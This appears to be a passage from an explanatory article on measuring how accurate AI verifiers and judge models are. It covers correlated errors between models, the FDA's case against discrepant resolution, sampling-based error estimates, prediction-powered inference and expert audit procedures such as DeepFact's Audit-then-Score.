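| What the three programs had in common or varied | Share of the independent gain, all alike | Share of the independent gain, at least two kinds |
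|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. Stronger models also had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The studies used different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Even the best pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, was slightly less reliable (0.97) than GPT-OSS alone (0.98).

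Programs that failed in different patterns had sometimes made the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem about connecting points on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of considering totals such as the grid's size and ignoring where the points lay. A statistical test based only on which test cases fail can therefore underestimate how similar the reasoning behind the programs is.

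Researchers can prompt models to write more varied programs. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured how many distinct algorithms appeared in programs from 24 models. Pooling all the models raised the diversity score from 4.32 to 6.69, but one model prompted for different solutions scored 8.83. The score does not measure failures, and different algorithms may still contain the same misunderstanding. Choosing the most common solution is also risky because models frequently converge on the same incorrect program, which *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls the "popularity trap".

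### Voting can help without independence

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but need not eliminate it. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one excellent version and cheaper in the long run. Knight and Leveson's data partly support this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from these data that a single version failed on an average of 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three versions failed on an average of 37, a 19-fold improvement. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

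Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless doubted that Hatton's conclusion holds in general. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor faults the experimenters simulated. The gain tended to be smaller when the individual versions were more reliable, the opposite of the trend in Knight and Leveson's data. A developer who needs to know how much voting will help therefore has to measure how often the versions fail together.

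Much of the benefit of voting among the coding agents' programs came from outvoting one bad program. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures in a million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majorities. The bad program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of the single programs' failures, and any two correct programs could outvote it. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting didn't protect against the fault about circles when two of the three programs had it. They outvoted the correct one, and the group failed on about 419 inputs, as a single faulty program did.

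A much larger vote would have avoided even this. No more than eight of the 27 students' programs failed on the same input, and 27 of the 48 agents' programs never failed, so the majority of each full collection was always right. Comparing each program with that majority would have identified every failure that the researchers found. But they could know this only because they had a reference program to check the majority against. The majority of Kohli's nine AI judges was often wrong, and the votes alone would not have shown this.

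## Why settling only the disagreements misleads

Knight and Leveson could check every output of 27 programs because running one more program takes almost no effort. Checking an AI verifier's verdicts by hand takes an expert far more effort, so a team may use the expert only for cases where the verifier and a comparator disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. The team runs both on every case, sends the mismatches to the expert, and corrects the verifier's score by treating the expert's answers as the truth. The corrected score is usually too high because it counts every agreement as correct.

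Medical laboratories have used the same procedure, which they call *discrepant resolution*, to evaluate new diagnostic tests since at least the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such tests, advises against it. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests with two possible results, so the reasoning also applies to AI verifiers that accept or reject.

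### Accuracy and percent agreement

Two numbers describe how well a diagnostic test works. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. For an AI verifier that looks for false claims, a rejection is the positive result, so its sensitivity is the share of false claims it rejects and its specificity is the share of true claims it accepts.

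The FDA reserves the terms *sensitivity* and *specificity* for comparisons with a reference standard, because without one nobody has established who has the condition. When a manufacturer compares a new test with another imperfect test, the FDA recommends the terms *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*. The arithmetic is the same, but the denominators differ. Positive percent agreement is the share of people positive on the comparator who also test positive on the new test, and some people in that denominator may not have the condition.

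The FDA asks for both percentages because overall agreement can hide a weakness. In one of its examples, two tests each match the comparator on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches only 67.8% of the comparator's positives, while the other matches 97.6%.

AI studies would also be clearer if they distinguished agreement from accuracy. In *False Confidence* (2026), a model outlined parts of the spine on 76 medical images. Its outlines scored 0.897 against experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect overlap, and 0.973 against those of another model that had learned partly from the same expert examples. The second score measures agreement, and it overstates the model's accuracy because the two models share mistakes. Some of the dataset's published labels were also produced by a model in this way, so anyone who tests against them will overestimate a model's accuracy.

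### Nine disagreements among 220 patients

The FDA's main example is an invented study of 220 patients. Every patient gets both a new test and a comparator test, and a reference standard establishes who has the condition.

| New test | Comparator | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it | New test's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
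| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 | 6 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 169 | 8 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, and both are wrong about 7 of these. The new test is wrong about 1 of the 9 patients on whom they disagree. Seven of its eight errors are therefore among the agreements, which discrepant resolution does not recheck.

Suppose the laboratory applies the reference standard only to the 9 patients on whom the tests disagree. It finds that 6 of them have the condition, and it assumes that the 40 patients with two positive results have it too. That makes 46 patients, of whom the new test detected 45, so its sensitivity appears to be 45/46, or 97.8%. The true figure is 44/51, or 86.3%. The laboratory counted one healthy patient as a correct detection and left out six patients whose condition both tests missed.

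The revised table also shows agreement on 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%. The new test's true accuracy is 212/220, or 96.4%, so the original agreement of 95.9% was much closer. If the new test were a verifier and the patients with the condition were false claims, the verifier would have accepted 7 false claims, but the revised table would show only one.

Even the original agreement figures apply only to groups with a similar share of affected patients. The FDA shows that if the study had included four times as many people without the condition, positive percent agreement would have fallen from 90.9% to 76.8%, even though both tests performed as before. An AI verifier's agreement with a comparator could change in the same way on a collection with fewer false claims.

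Researchers still use discrepant resolution. Han, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Performance of the Xpert CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, compared a new 90-minute test for chlamydia with an established one on 1,042 cervical swabs. The tests agreed on 1,010. Independent laboratories sequenced DNA from the other 32 and supported the new test on 19. Positive percent agreement had been 94.9%, but after this step the researchers reported a sensitivity of 99.4%. Nobody sequenced the 842 swabs that both tests had called negative. If the tests had missed the bacterium on just 9 of those, the sensitivity would have been 94.7%. (The new test's manufacturer helped fund the study and employed two of its authors.)

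Retesting the mismatches does no harm if researchers keep the results separate from the main agreement figures. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes what the retests found but does not change its main agreement figures.

### Why the score can only rise

A disagreement becomes an agreement if the third judge sides with the verifier, and stays a disagreement if it sides with the comparator. Nobody rechecks the agreements, so the corrected score can't be lower than the original.

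The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the score. In the example of 220 patients, four or five of the nine disagreements would go in the new test's favour, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. A third judge that got all nine wrong would still raise it slightly, to 96.4%.

The size of the increase depends on how often the third judge agrees with the verifier, whether or not the judge is right. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the verifier was right on 91 and agreed with the comparator on 92. Of the 8 claims on which the two disagreed, the verifier was right on 5.

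| Third judge | Mismatches decided for the verifier | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the comparator's verdict | 0 | 92% |
| Flips a coin | 4 on average | 96% |
| Is always right | 5 | 97% |
| Always repeats the verifier's verdict | 8 | 100% |

None of these procedures gives the true accuracy of 91%, and the perfect judge produces a worse estimate than the judge that copies the comparator. The perfect judge identifies the 3 errors that the verifier made alone, but it never reviews the 6 errors that both models made.

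A third model of the same kind as the first two adds even less. It isn't run on the errors they share either, and where they disagree, it may agree with whichever one it resembles more. According to the FDA, a third test that is not a reference standard gives little or no usable information about the new test's performance, and running either of the original tests again gives none.

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) expresses the final label from discrepant resolution as a formula equivalent to a majority vote among the new test, the comparator and the third judge. The new test therefore helps choose the answers it is scored against. Hadgu calls discrepant resolution unscientific for this reason.

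Some studies take this vote explicitly. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* used a third method to retest the samples on which the first two disagreed, and counted a virus as present if two of the three methods had found it. It then scored both original methods against that result.

*DRBench Pro* used a third person to settle disagreements between two human annotators. This is different because the process doesn't use the output of the model under test, so the model can't influence the answers. The FDA accepts a reference that combines several methods in a fixed sequence, provided that the new test's result plays no part in it.

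### When the correction helps and when it hurts

The bias has a simple formula if the third judge is always right. Let p₁ be the verifier's error rate, p₂ the comparator's and b the rate of shared error, as before. After the correction, the only errors that still count against the verifier are those it made alone, which are a share p₁ − b of all cases. Therefore

corrected score = 1 − (p₁ − b) = true accuracy + b.

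The corrected score is too high by exactly the rate of shared error, b. In the FDA's example, b is 7/220, or 3.2%, which is the difference between 96.4% and 99.5%, apart from rounding.

The uncorrected agreement rate differs from the true accuracy by 2b − p₂, so it can be too high or too low. The correction brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the verifier shares less than a third of the comparator's errors (p₂ > 3b). In the FDA's example, the new test shares 7 of the comparator's 15 errors, which is more than a third, so the correction made the estimate worse.

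This condition also explains why the method appeals to people who evaluate a good new test against a poor old one. Most disagreements are then the old test's errors, so scoring the new test by its agreement with the old one makes it look worse than it is. Subtil and colleagues consider a new test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The old test and the third test each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of patients have the disease. If all three tests err independently, the new test's estimated sensitivity under their formulas is 56% with the old test alone as the reference. After discrepant resolution it is 94%, which is too high but much closer to the true 90%.

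Subtil and colleagues found that when errors were independent, discrepant resolution was the best of four simple methods for most of the values they tried around this example. They also warn that it overestimates accuracy more often than the other three. Lipman and Astles had already concluded in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) that the bias is usually upward.

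Similar AI models are unlikely to meet the condition. Judging by the error rates and correlation Kohli measured, two typical judges from the panel of nine would each miss well over half of the cases the other missed. The task had three labels, so they could sometimes choose different wrong ones, but the overlap is still far above a third. For a verifier and comparator like these, correcting the mismatches would probably make the estimate worse.

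The same procedure can also leave mistakes in an answer key, as it did when Scarinci and colleagues sent an expert only the labels that lacked majority support from their AI panel.

### What the disagreements do show

If the third judge is a reference standard, settling the disagreements does show which side is right more often. In the FDA's example, the new test was right on 8 of the 9 disputed patients and the comparator on 1. The comparator therefore made 7 more errors than the new test among these 220 patients. The difference is 7 no matter how often both tests were wrong about the same patient, because each shared error counts against both.

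But the disagreements don't show how many errors either test made in total. The comparator made 15 errors and the new test made 8, so the comparator made about twice as many. Someone who saw only those 9 patients might conclude that it makes eight times as many. The FDA adds that the difference may not carry over to a group in which the condition is more or less common.

A well-known study from 2024 allows the same kind of conclusion. SAFE, a fact-checker from Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a language model to divide a long answer into individual facts and search Google for evidence about each one. Its ratings matched existing human ratings on 72% of 16,011 facts. The researchers then settled a sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE was right in 76 of them and the human raters in 19, as The Decoder reported. The researchers called this performance "superhuman", a word that some experts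 questioned in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*.

The result is good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than those raters. If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE's accuracy on the disagreements was 57 percentage points higher than the raters'. Disagreements made up 28% of the facts, so its advantage across all the facts was about 16 points. However, the raters were limited to preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web, so some of the advantage may come from better sources.

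The 100 cases don't establish SAFE's own accuracy, because they were all disagreements. Adding the disagreements SAFE got right to the 72% of facts on which both sides agreed gives an accuracy of about 93%, but only if both sides were right on all of the roughly 11,500 facts they agreed on. If they shared a mistake on one in ten of those facts, SAFE's accuracy would be about 86%.

In the later paper *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators with full internet access judge all 786 facts in a sample from AI-written biographies, instead of only the disputed ones. All three agreed on 685. The majority verdict served as the answer, and SAFE matched it on 84.5% of the facts. This figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier 93%, because the two studies used different facts and Zhao's team was presenting a rival fact-checker.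 Still, errors that SAFE shared with the 2024 raters could explain part of the gap.

Disagreements can also help researchers discover why two judges differ. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a physician reviewed 74 cases in which one human annotator had contradicted seven unanimous AI judges, along with 15 control cases. The physician identified six recurring features of the answers that seemed to cause disagreement, but couldn't always find a reason. The review couldn't measure how often all the judges were wrong, because the 74 cases excluded any mistake that the annotator shared with the seven models.

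### An audit that included the passes

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limitation. It audited four benchmarks that test whether AI agents can use software tools, for instance to change a customer's booking. Each benchmark's verifier is an automatic scorer that passes or fails the agent. Two of the scorers rely mainly on fixed rules and two on language models.

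The audit appears to include cases where nobody had reason to suspect a mistake. According to the paper's account of the experiment, three experts reviewed the complete records of all 496 tasks, which took 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per task. They overturned passes as well as failures. However, the paper's description of its method mentions experts inspecting "each flagged instance", which would suggest that they looked only at suspicious cases.

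The experts disagreed with the official result on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. The rate ranged from 9.8% for one rule-based scorer to 30.5% for one that used a language model. Because the experts reviewed every task, these figures estimate how often the scorers were wrong, if the experts were right. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report hiding the official results from the experts, so those results may have influenced the experts' judgments. The researchers also introduce their own benchmark, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the others.

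On the benchmark with the lowest rate, τ²-Bench, the experts found 8 wrongful failures and 3 wrongful passes among 112 tasks. In one wrongful failure, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer required the figure 1628, which included cancelled reservations. In one wrongful pass, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without starting the return. The scorer passed it because the database had not changed and no rule required the return.

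These 11 cases show how checking only one kind of result can distort a score. If the experts had reviewed only the official failures, they would have added 8 tasks to the agent's score. Reviewing the passes as well reduced the gain to 5. A team that can't review everything could still check a random sample of the undisputed cases.

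## Estimating a verifier's error rate from a small checked sample

Discrepant resolution fails because it leaves the agreements unchecked, but checking a random sample of them fixes this. The FDA accepts studies that apply a reference standard to every case where two tests disagree and to a random sample of the cases where they agree. Researchers then have to weight each group by its size, because the ordinary accuracy formulas are biased when one group is checked at a higher rate than the other.

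### Weighting the two groups

Suppose a verifier and a comparator judge N cases and agree on A of them. An expert checks every disagreement and finds d verifier errors. The expert also checks n randomly chosen agreements and finds that both models are wrong on k of them. Then

estimated error rate = (d + A × k/n) / N.

The formula scales the k errors up to the whole group of agreements because they come from a sample, while the d errors are already a complete count.

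In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the tests agreed on 211 and disagreed on 9, and the new test was wrong about 1 of those 9. If the expert checks 60 agreements and finds 2 wrong, the estimated error rate is (1 + 211 × 2/60)/220, or 3.7%. The true rate is 8/220, or 3.6%. Dividing the 3 errors found by the 69 cases checked would give 4.3%, which is too high because disagreements make up 13% of the checked cases but only 4% of all cases.

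The uncertainty comes entirely from the agreements that nobody checked. Writing q for k/n,

variance ≈ (A/N)² × (1 − n/A) × q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

The method is right on average, but with only 60 checks it is imprecise. Its standard error, the square root of the variance, is 1.9 percentage points. Because the sample contains so few errors, an exact calculation is safer than adding and subtracting standard errors. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 errors among the 220 cases, or 1.4% to 10%.

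The FDA also accepts a simpler design, a random sample of all cases. In this example, checking 69 cases drawn at random from the 220 would give the same standard error of 1.9 points. Checking every disagreement improves the estimate only if many of the verifier's errors are among the disagreements, and here 7 of the 8 errors are among the agreements.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If all 60 agreements prove correct, the formula gives an error rate of 0.5% and a variance of zero. The zero variance is misleading because 151 agreements remain unchecked. As a rule of thumb, when n random checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% of the agreements for 60 checks and 1% for 300. For 60 checks from a group of only 211, the exact limit is 8 cases, or 3.8%. In the FDA's example, a random sample of 60 would miss all seven shared errors about 9% of the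 time.

A low overall error rate can hide many false acceptances. Suppose a verifier and a second model both accept 171 claims, 6 of which are false. An expert checks a random 60 of these, all of which turn out to be true, and every claim that the models did not both accept. The expert finds 45 false claims in total, and the verifier rejected 44 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of false claims it rejects) appears to be 97.8%. But up to 6 more false claims could plausibly remain among the 111 that nobody checked, which would lower the sensitivity to 86.3%. A team that cares most about false acceptances should therefore use most of its checks on claims that both models accepted.

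### Correcting a cheap judge with labelled cases

Because expert checks are expensive, researchers typically have a judge model mark thousands of another model's answers and experts mark a few hundred, then use the experts' labels to correct the judge's total. The same correction works for a verifier if the comparator acts as the judge and marks the verifier right whenever the two agree.

Rogan and Gladen published one such formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's accepted answers include some wrong ones and omit some right ones, and solving for the true share gives

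share of answers that are right = (share accepted + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to mathematics questions and accepted 82.2% of them. On the labelled questions, Mistral had accepted 94.7% of the right responses and rejected 56.9% of the wrong ones. Correcting for these rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.822 + 0.569 − 1)/(0.947 + 0.569 − 1), or about 76%. Qwen's actual accuracy was 73.5%.

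The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes that a and r are the same for the new answers as for the labelled ones. The labelled sample can contain any mixture of right and wrong answers, so a team may add wrong ones to measure r well. The formula becomes unstable when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of ten points in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and a version of its method lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

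*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the total directly, without estimating a and r:

estimate = share accepted among all answers + average of (truth − verdict) among labelled answers.

Let truth be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the verdict be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Suppose a judge accepts 82% of several thousand answers. Experts label a random 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 8. The correction is the average of truth minus verdict in this sample, which is (8 − 24)/200, or −8 percentage points. Adding it to 82% gives an estimate that 74% of all the answers are right.

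This method requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. In return, the judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average whatever the sample sizes, and derives its variance. When there are many unlabelled answers and m labelled ones, the variance is close to

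(judge's error rate − bias²) / m,

where the bias is the gap between the share accepted and the share that is right. In the example, the standard error is 2.8 points. The 200 labels alone would have given 3.1 points, so the judge's verdicts were worth about 50 extra labels. A refinement called PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. The best weight here is about 0.63, which makes the 200 labels worth about 290. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate depends on the labels alone.

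Such corrections tend to help in practice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a related method on four collections of short texts. On average, both gave results closer to a reference analysis than a small number of expert labels did. The study treated the expert labels as true.

### Why a similar comparator saves few labels

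In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the true scores and the judge's scores. The Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimators, implies that the judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when unlabelled cases are plentiful. The proof must still show that ρ² is at most one half, which would make the multiplier at most 2.

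If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it checks, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are right. The model's mistakes consist of those the judge catches and those it misses. The judge's mistakes are the ones it misses plus its false alarms, which are right answers that it marks wrong. Since the missed mistakes count in both totals, the judge must have at least as many false alarms as catches. Only more labels can show which of the answers it marks wrong are right.

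Suppose a model and its judge each make 10 mistakes on 100 answers. If the judge catches all 10 of the model's mistakes, its own 10 mistakes are all false alarms, and each label is as informative as about 1.8 labels without the judge. If it catches only 5, each label is as informative as about 1.25. The judge misses the errors it shares with the model, so it saves fewer labels as the two models become more alike. In the FDA's example, the comparator catches 1 of the new test's 8 errors and raises 8 false alarms. Using it as a judge would make 200 labels as informative as about 201.

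Dorner and colleagues measured the multiplier on two tests, using models released in 2024 or earlier. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot replies was better, the multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

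The limit does not apply when checking is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge. However, Dorner and colleagues showed that for any rate of agreement with the labels from 50% to just under 100%, there are cases in which the judge's verdicts do not reduce the number of labels needed.

### One correction for two models

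Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because the judge's errors may affect them differently. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, in which several models are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where it is wrong. Scoring these models by the judge's answers exactly reverses their true order, because each extra right answer contradicts the judge and is marked wrong.

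Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily help. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction based on Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
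| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction applied Qwen's rate to both models, so it treated many of Gemma's correct responses as wrong. A shared Rogan-Gladen correction divides the raw difference by J, which was 0.38 for Qwen, so it enlarges the difference and can't reverse its direction when it is wrong. Separate corrections avoided the confident mistake, but the Rogan-Gladen version was too imprecise to be useful and PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead.

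Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before applying a shared correction. This would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma. It would not have been enough in mathematics, because the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may not be errors, because Fiedler asked the judges whether a model's reasoning was accurate and sufficient but scored them on whether the model's final answer was right. A judge that rejected poor reasoning behind a correct answer would count as wrong. Still, a team that measures a verifier's error rates on one model's output can't assume they hold for another's.

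### How many reported failures are real

A verifier's rejections also need checking, because people often report them as failures of the model being verified. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked rejections by the verifier VeriScore while comparing five training methods meant to make models more truthful. VeriScore splits a long answer into claims and checks each one against ten web search results.

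Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The claims came from six versions of a model, split as equally as possible between those VeriScore had accepted and those it had rejected. The researchers agreed with each other on 203 claims. Among these, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

So about a third of the failures that VeriScore reported in this group were false rejections. Even the confirmed 65% were not all false claims. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence didn't settle it, so a true claim could fail because the search had missed the right page. The results also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues used Wikipedia articles instead, the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

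The two percentages can correct VeriScore's totals using the same weighting as the estimate for agreements and disagreements. In biographies by the original model, VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims. If 97% of those and 35% of the rejected claims were supported, the corrected share of supported claims is 0.43 × 97% + 0.57 × 35%, or about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit combined several models and two kinds of prompt. The 35% also appears to rest on only about 80 rejected claims, and it leaves out the claims on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably harder.

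### When the reference standard makes mistakes

All these methods treat the checked answers as true. If some are wrong, they cause the same biases as errors in any other comparator. Errors independent of the verifier's generally make it look less accurate than it is, while errors that overlap with the verifier's tend to make it look more accurate, as Subtil and colleagues show.

When the reference's error rate is known but the overlap between its errors and the verifier's isn't, the data still limit how accurate the verifier can be. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) derives the narrowest possible limits, which economists call *partial identification*. In one example, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the test under study matches it on 90% of cases. The test's sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80%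 to 100%. They are 100% if every disagreement is the reference's error, and 80% if the test shares all of the reference's errors and makes another 10% of its own.

The identity for the disagreement rate gives a simple version for overall error rates. If the verifier differs from the reference on a share D of the cases, and the reference is wrong on a share e, then

D − e ≤ verifier's error rate ≤ D + e.

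(If e is larger than D, the lower limit is e − D.)

An assumption about the overlap can narrow the range. Obradović considers tests that "tend to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. In his example, the assumption lowers the upper limit on accuracy from 100% to 90%. In general, a verifier with this tendency has an error rate of at least D, its disagreement rate with the reference. The assumption is reasonable when the reference labels come from a similar model, or from people who have seen the verifier's answer.

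The reference's error rate may be known only within a range, so the limits on the verifier's error rate have to allow for every value in that range. Suppose a verifier differs from expert labels on 8% of claims, and the experts are wrong on 2% to 5% of them. The verifier's error rate is then between 3% and 13%, or between 8% and 13% if it tends to make the same mistakes as the experts.

These limits can be narrow enough to change a conclusion. In one study, a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. Obradović assumed, based on other research, that PCR misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, which put the rapid test's true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%. If a swab picks up no virus, both tests are likely to miss the infection.

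Measuring the assumed error rate in the usual way would require another reference. Obradović suggests that doctors can sometimes learn this rate from later evidence, such as an autopsy or a patient's response to treatment.

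## When the reference labels come from experts

Researchers can measure how often expert labelers are wrong by hiding *known-answer items*, cases with established answers, among the ordinary cases they label. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with specialists who checked AI-written research reports in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden items. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the arguments of AI fact-checkers that disagreed with them. But the improved labels depend partly on models, and they are meant to test models.

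### How the researchers built the hidden items

The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each had published peer-reviewed work in their field and wrote six research questions about it. Three AI systems answered the questions with long reports, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so the labels apparently come from only five people. They judged about 40 sentences per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and the researchers later merged the last two labels into "unsupported".

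To make most of the hidden items, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and planted the kinds of mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study. In a sentence about antibiotic-resistance genes in soil, they swapped two citations so that each paper was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed the frequency of resistance genes from one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. They also changed a sentence about language learners to call persistence the primary factor behind listening scores, when the original had called it one of several. The researchers checked every planted error by hand. They only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than establishing whether an arbitrary claim is true.

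The other hidden items were supported claims. The researchers chose sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow point, such as a specific statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each sentence.

The researchers planned for hidden items to make up a quarter of each batch, with one supported item for every four that contained planted errors. The final test set has 621 claims, including 143 hidden items, 120 of which contain planted errors. After the specialists finished, the researchers showed them the hidden items and explained how each had been made. The specialists confirmed all but one of the answers (99.3%).

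### What 60.8% means

The specialists got 87 of the 143 hidden items (61%) right. Rejecting every item would have scored 84%, so the specialists' main weakness was accepting false statements. They must have missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the supported items they got right. They also reported high confidence in their labels.

Their accuracy on ordinary claims may have been much higher, because most ordinary claims are supported. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. If the specialists accepted every supported claim and caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, they would score exactly 60.8% on the hidden items. If they also caught errors in ordinary claims at the same rate, they would be right on about 87% of those claims. The hidden items are therefore good evidence that experts overlook many errors, but the 39% error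 rate on those items is not an estimate of how many labels in an expert-written answer key are wrong.

### Audit-then-Score, step by step

Huang and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of expert labels was too unreliable for this task, so they designed a procedure for revising the labels, called *Audit-then-Score*. It starts with the specialists' labels. A verifier, called the challenger, then gives a verdict on every claim and must submit evidence and a written explanation wherever it disagrees with the current label. An auditor, here the specialist, compares this submission with the reasons for the current label and accepts the challenger's verdict if its case is stronger. The researchers apply the accepted changes to produce a new version of the labels before they score the challenger.

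The specialists audited three challengers in turn. The researchers didn't tell them how good each challenger was, and warned them that the agents' verdicts and their own labels could both be wrong.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
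| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose research agent, and DeepFact-Eval is a verifier that Huang and colleagues built. The three audits took about a third of the experts' total time. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project for general readers, suggests that auditing worked better than labelling because an auditor can concentrate on comparing two finished arguments, while an expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment.

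Huang and colleagues also recorded how the specialists' answers changed. The shares match the accuracy figures for the first audit.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
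| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The specialists did not simply copy the agent. They reached an accuracy of 80.4%, higher than they or the agent had managed alone, whereas copying the agent everywhere would have given about 73%. They accepted the agent's challenge in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they were right.

The specialists and the agent were both wrong on 16 items, and independent errors would have produced about 15. So the agent's mistakes overlapped with the specialists' only slightly more than chance would predict, unlike those of the similar models in earlier sections. This is probably much of the reason its challenges were so useful.

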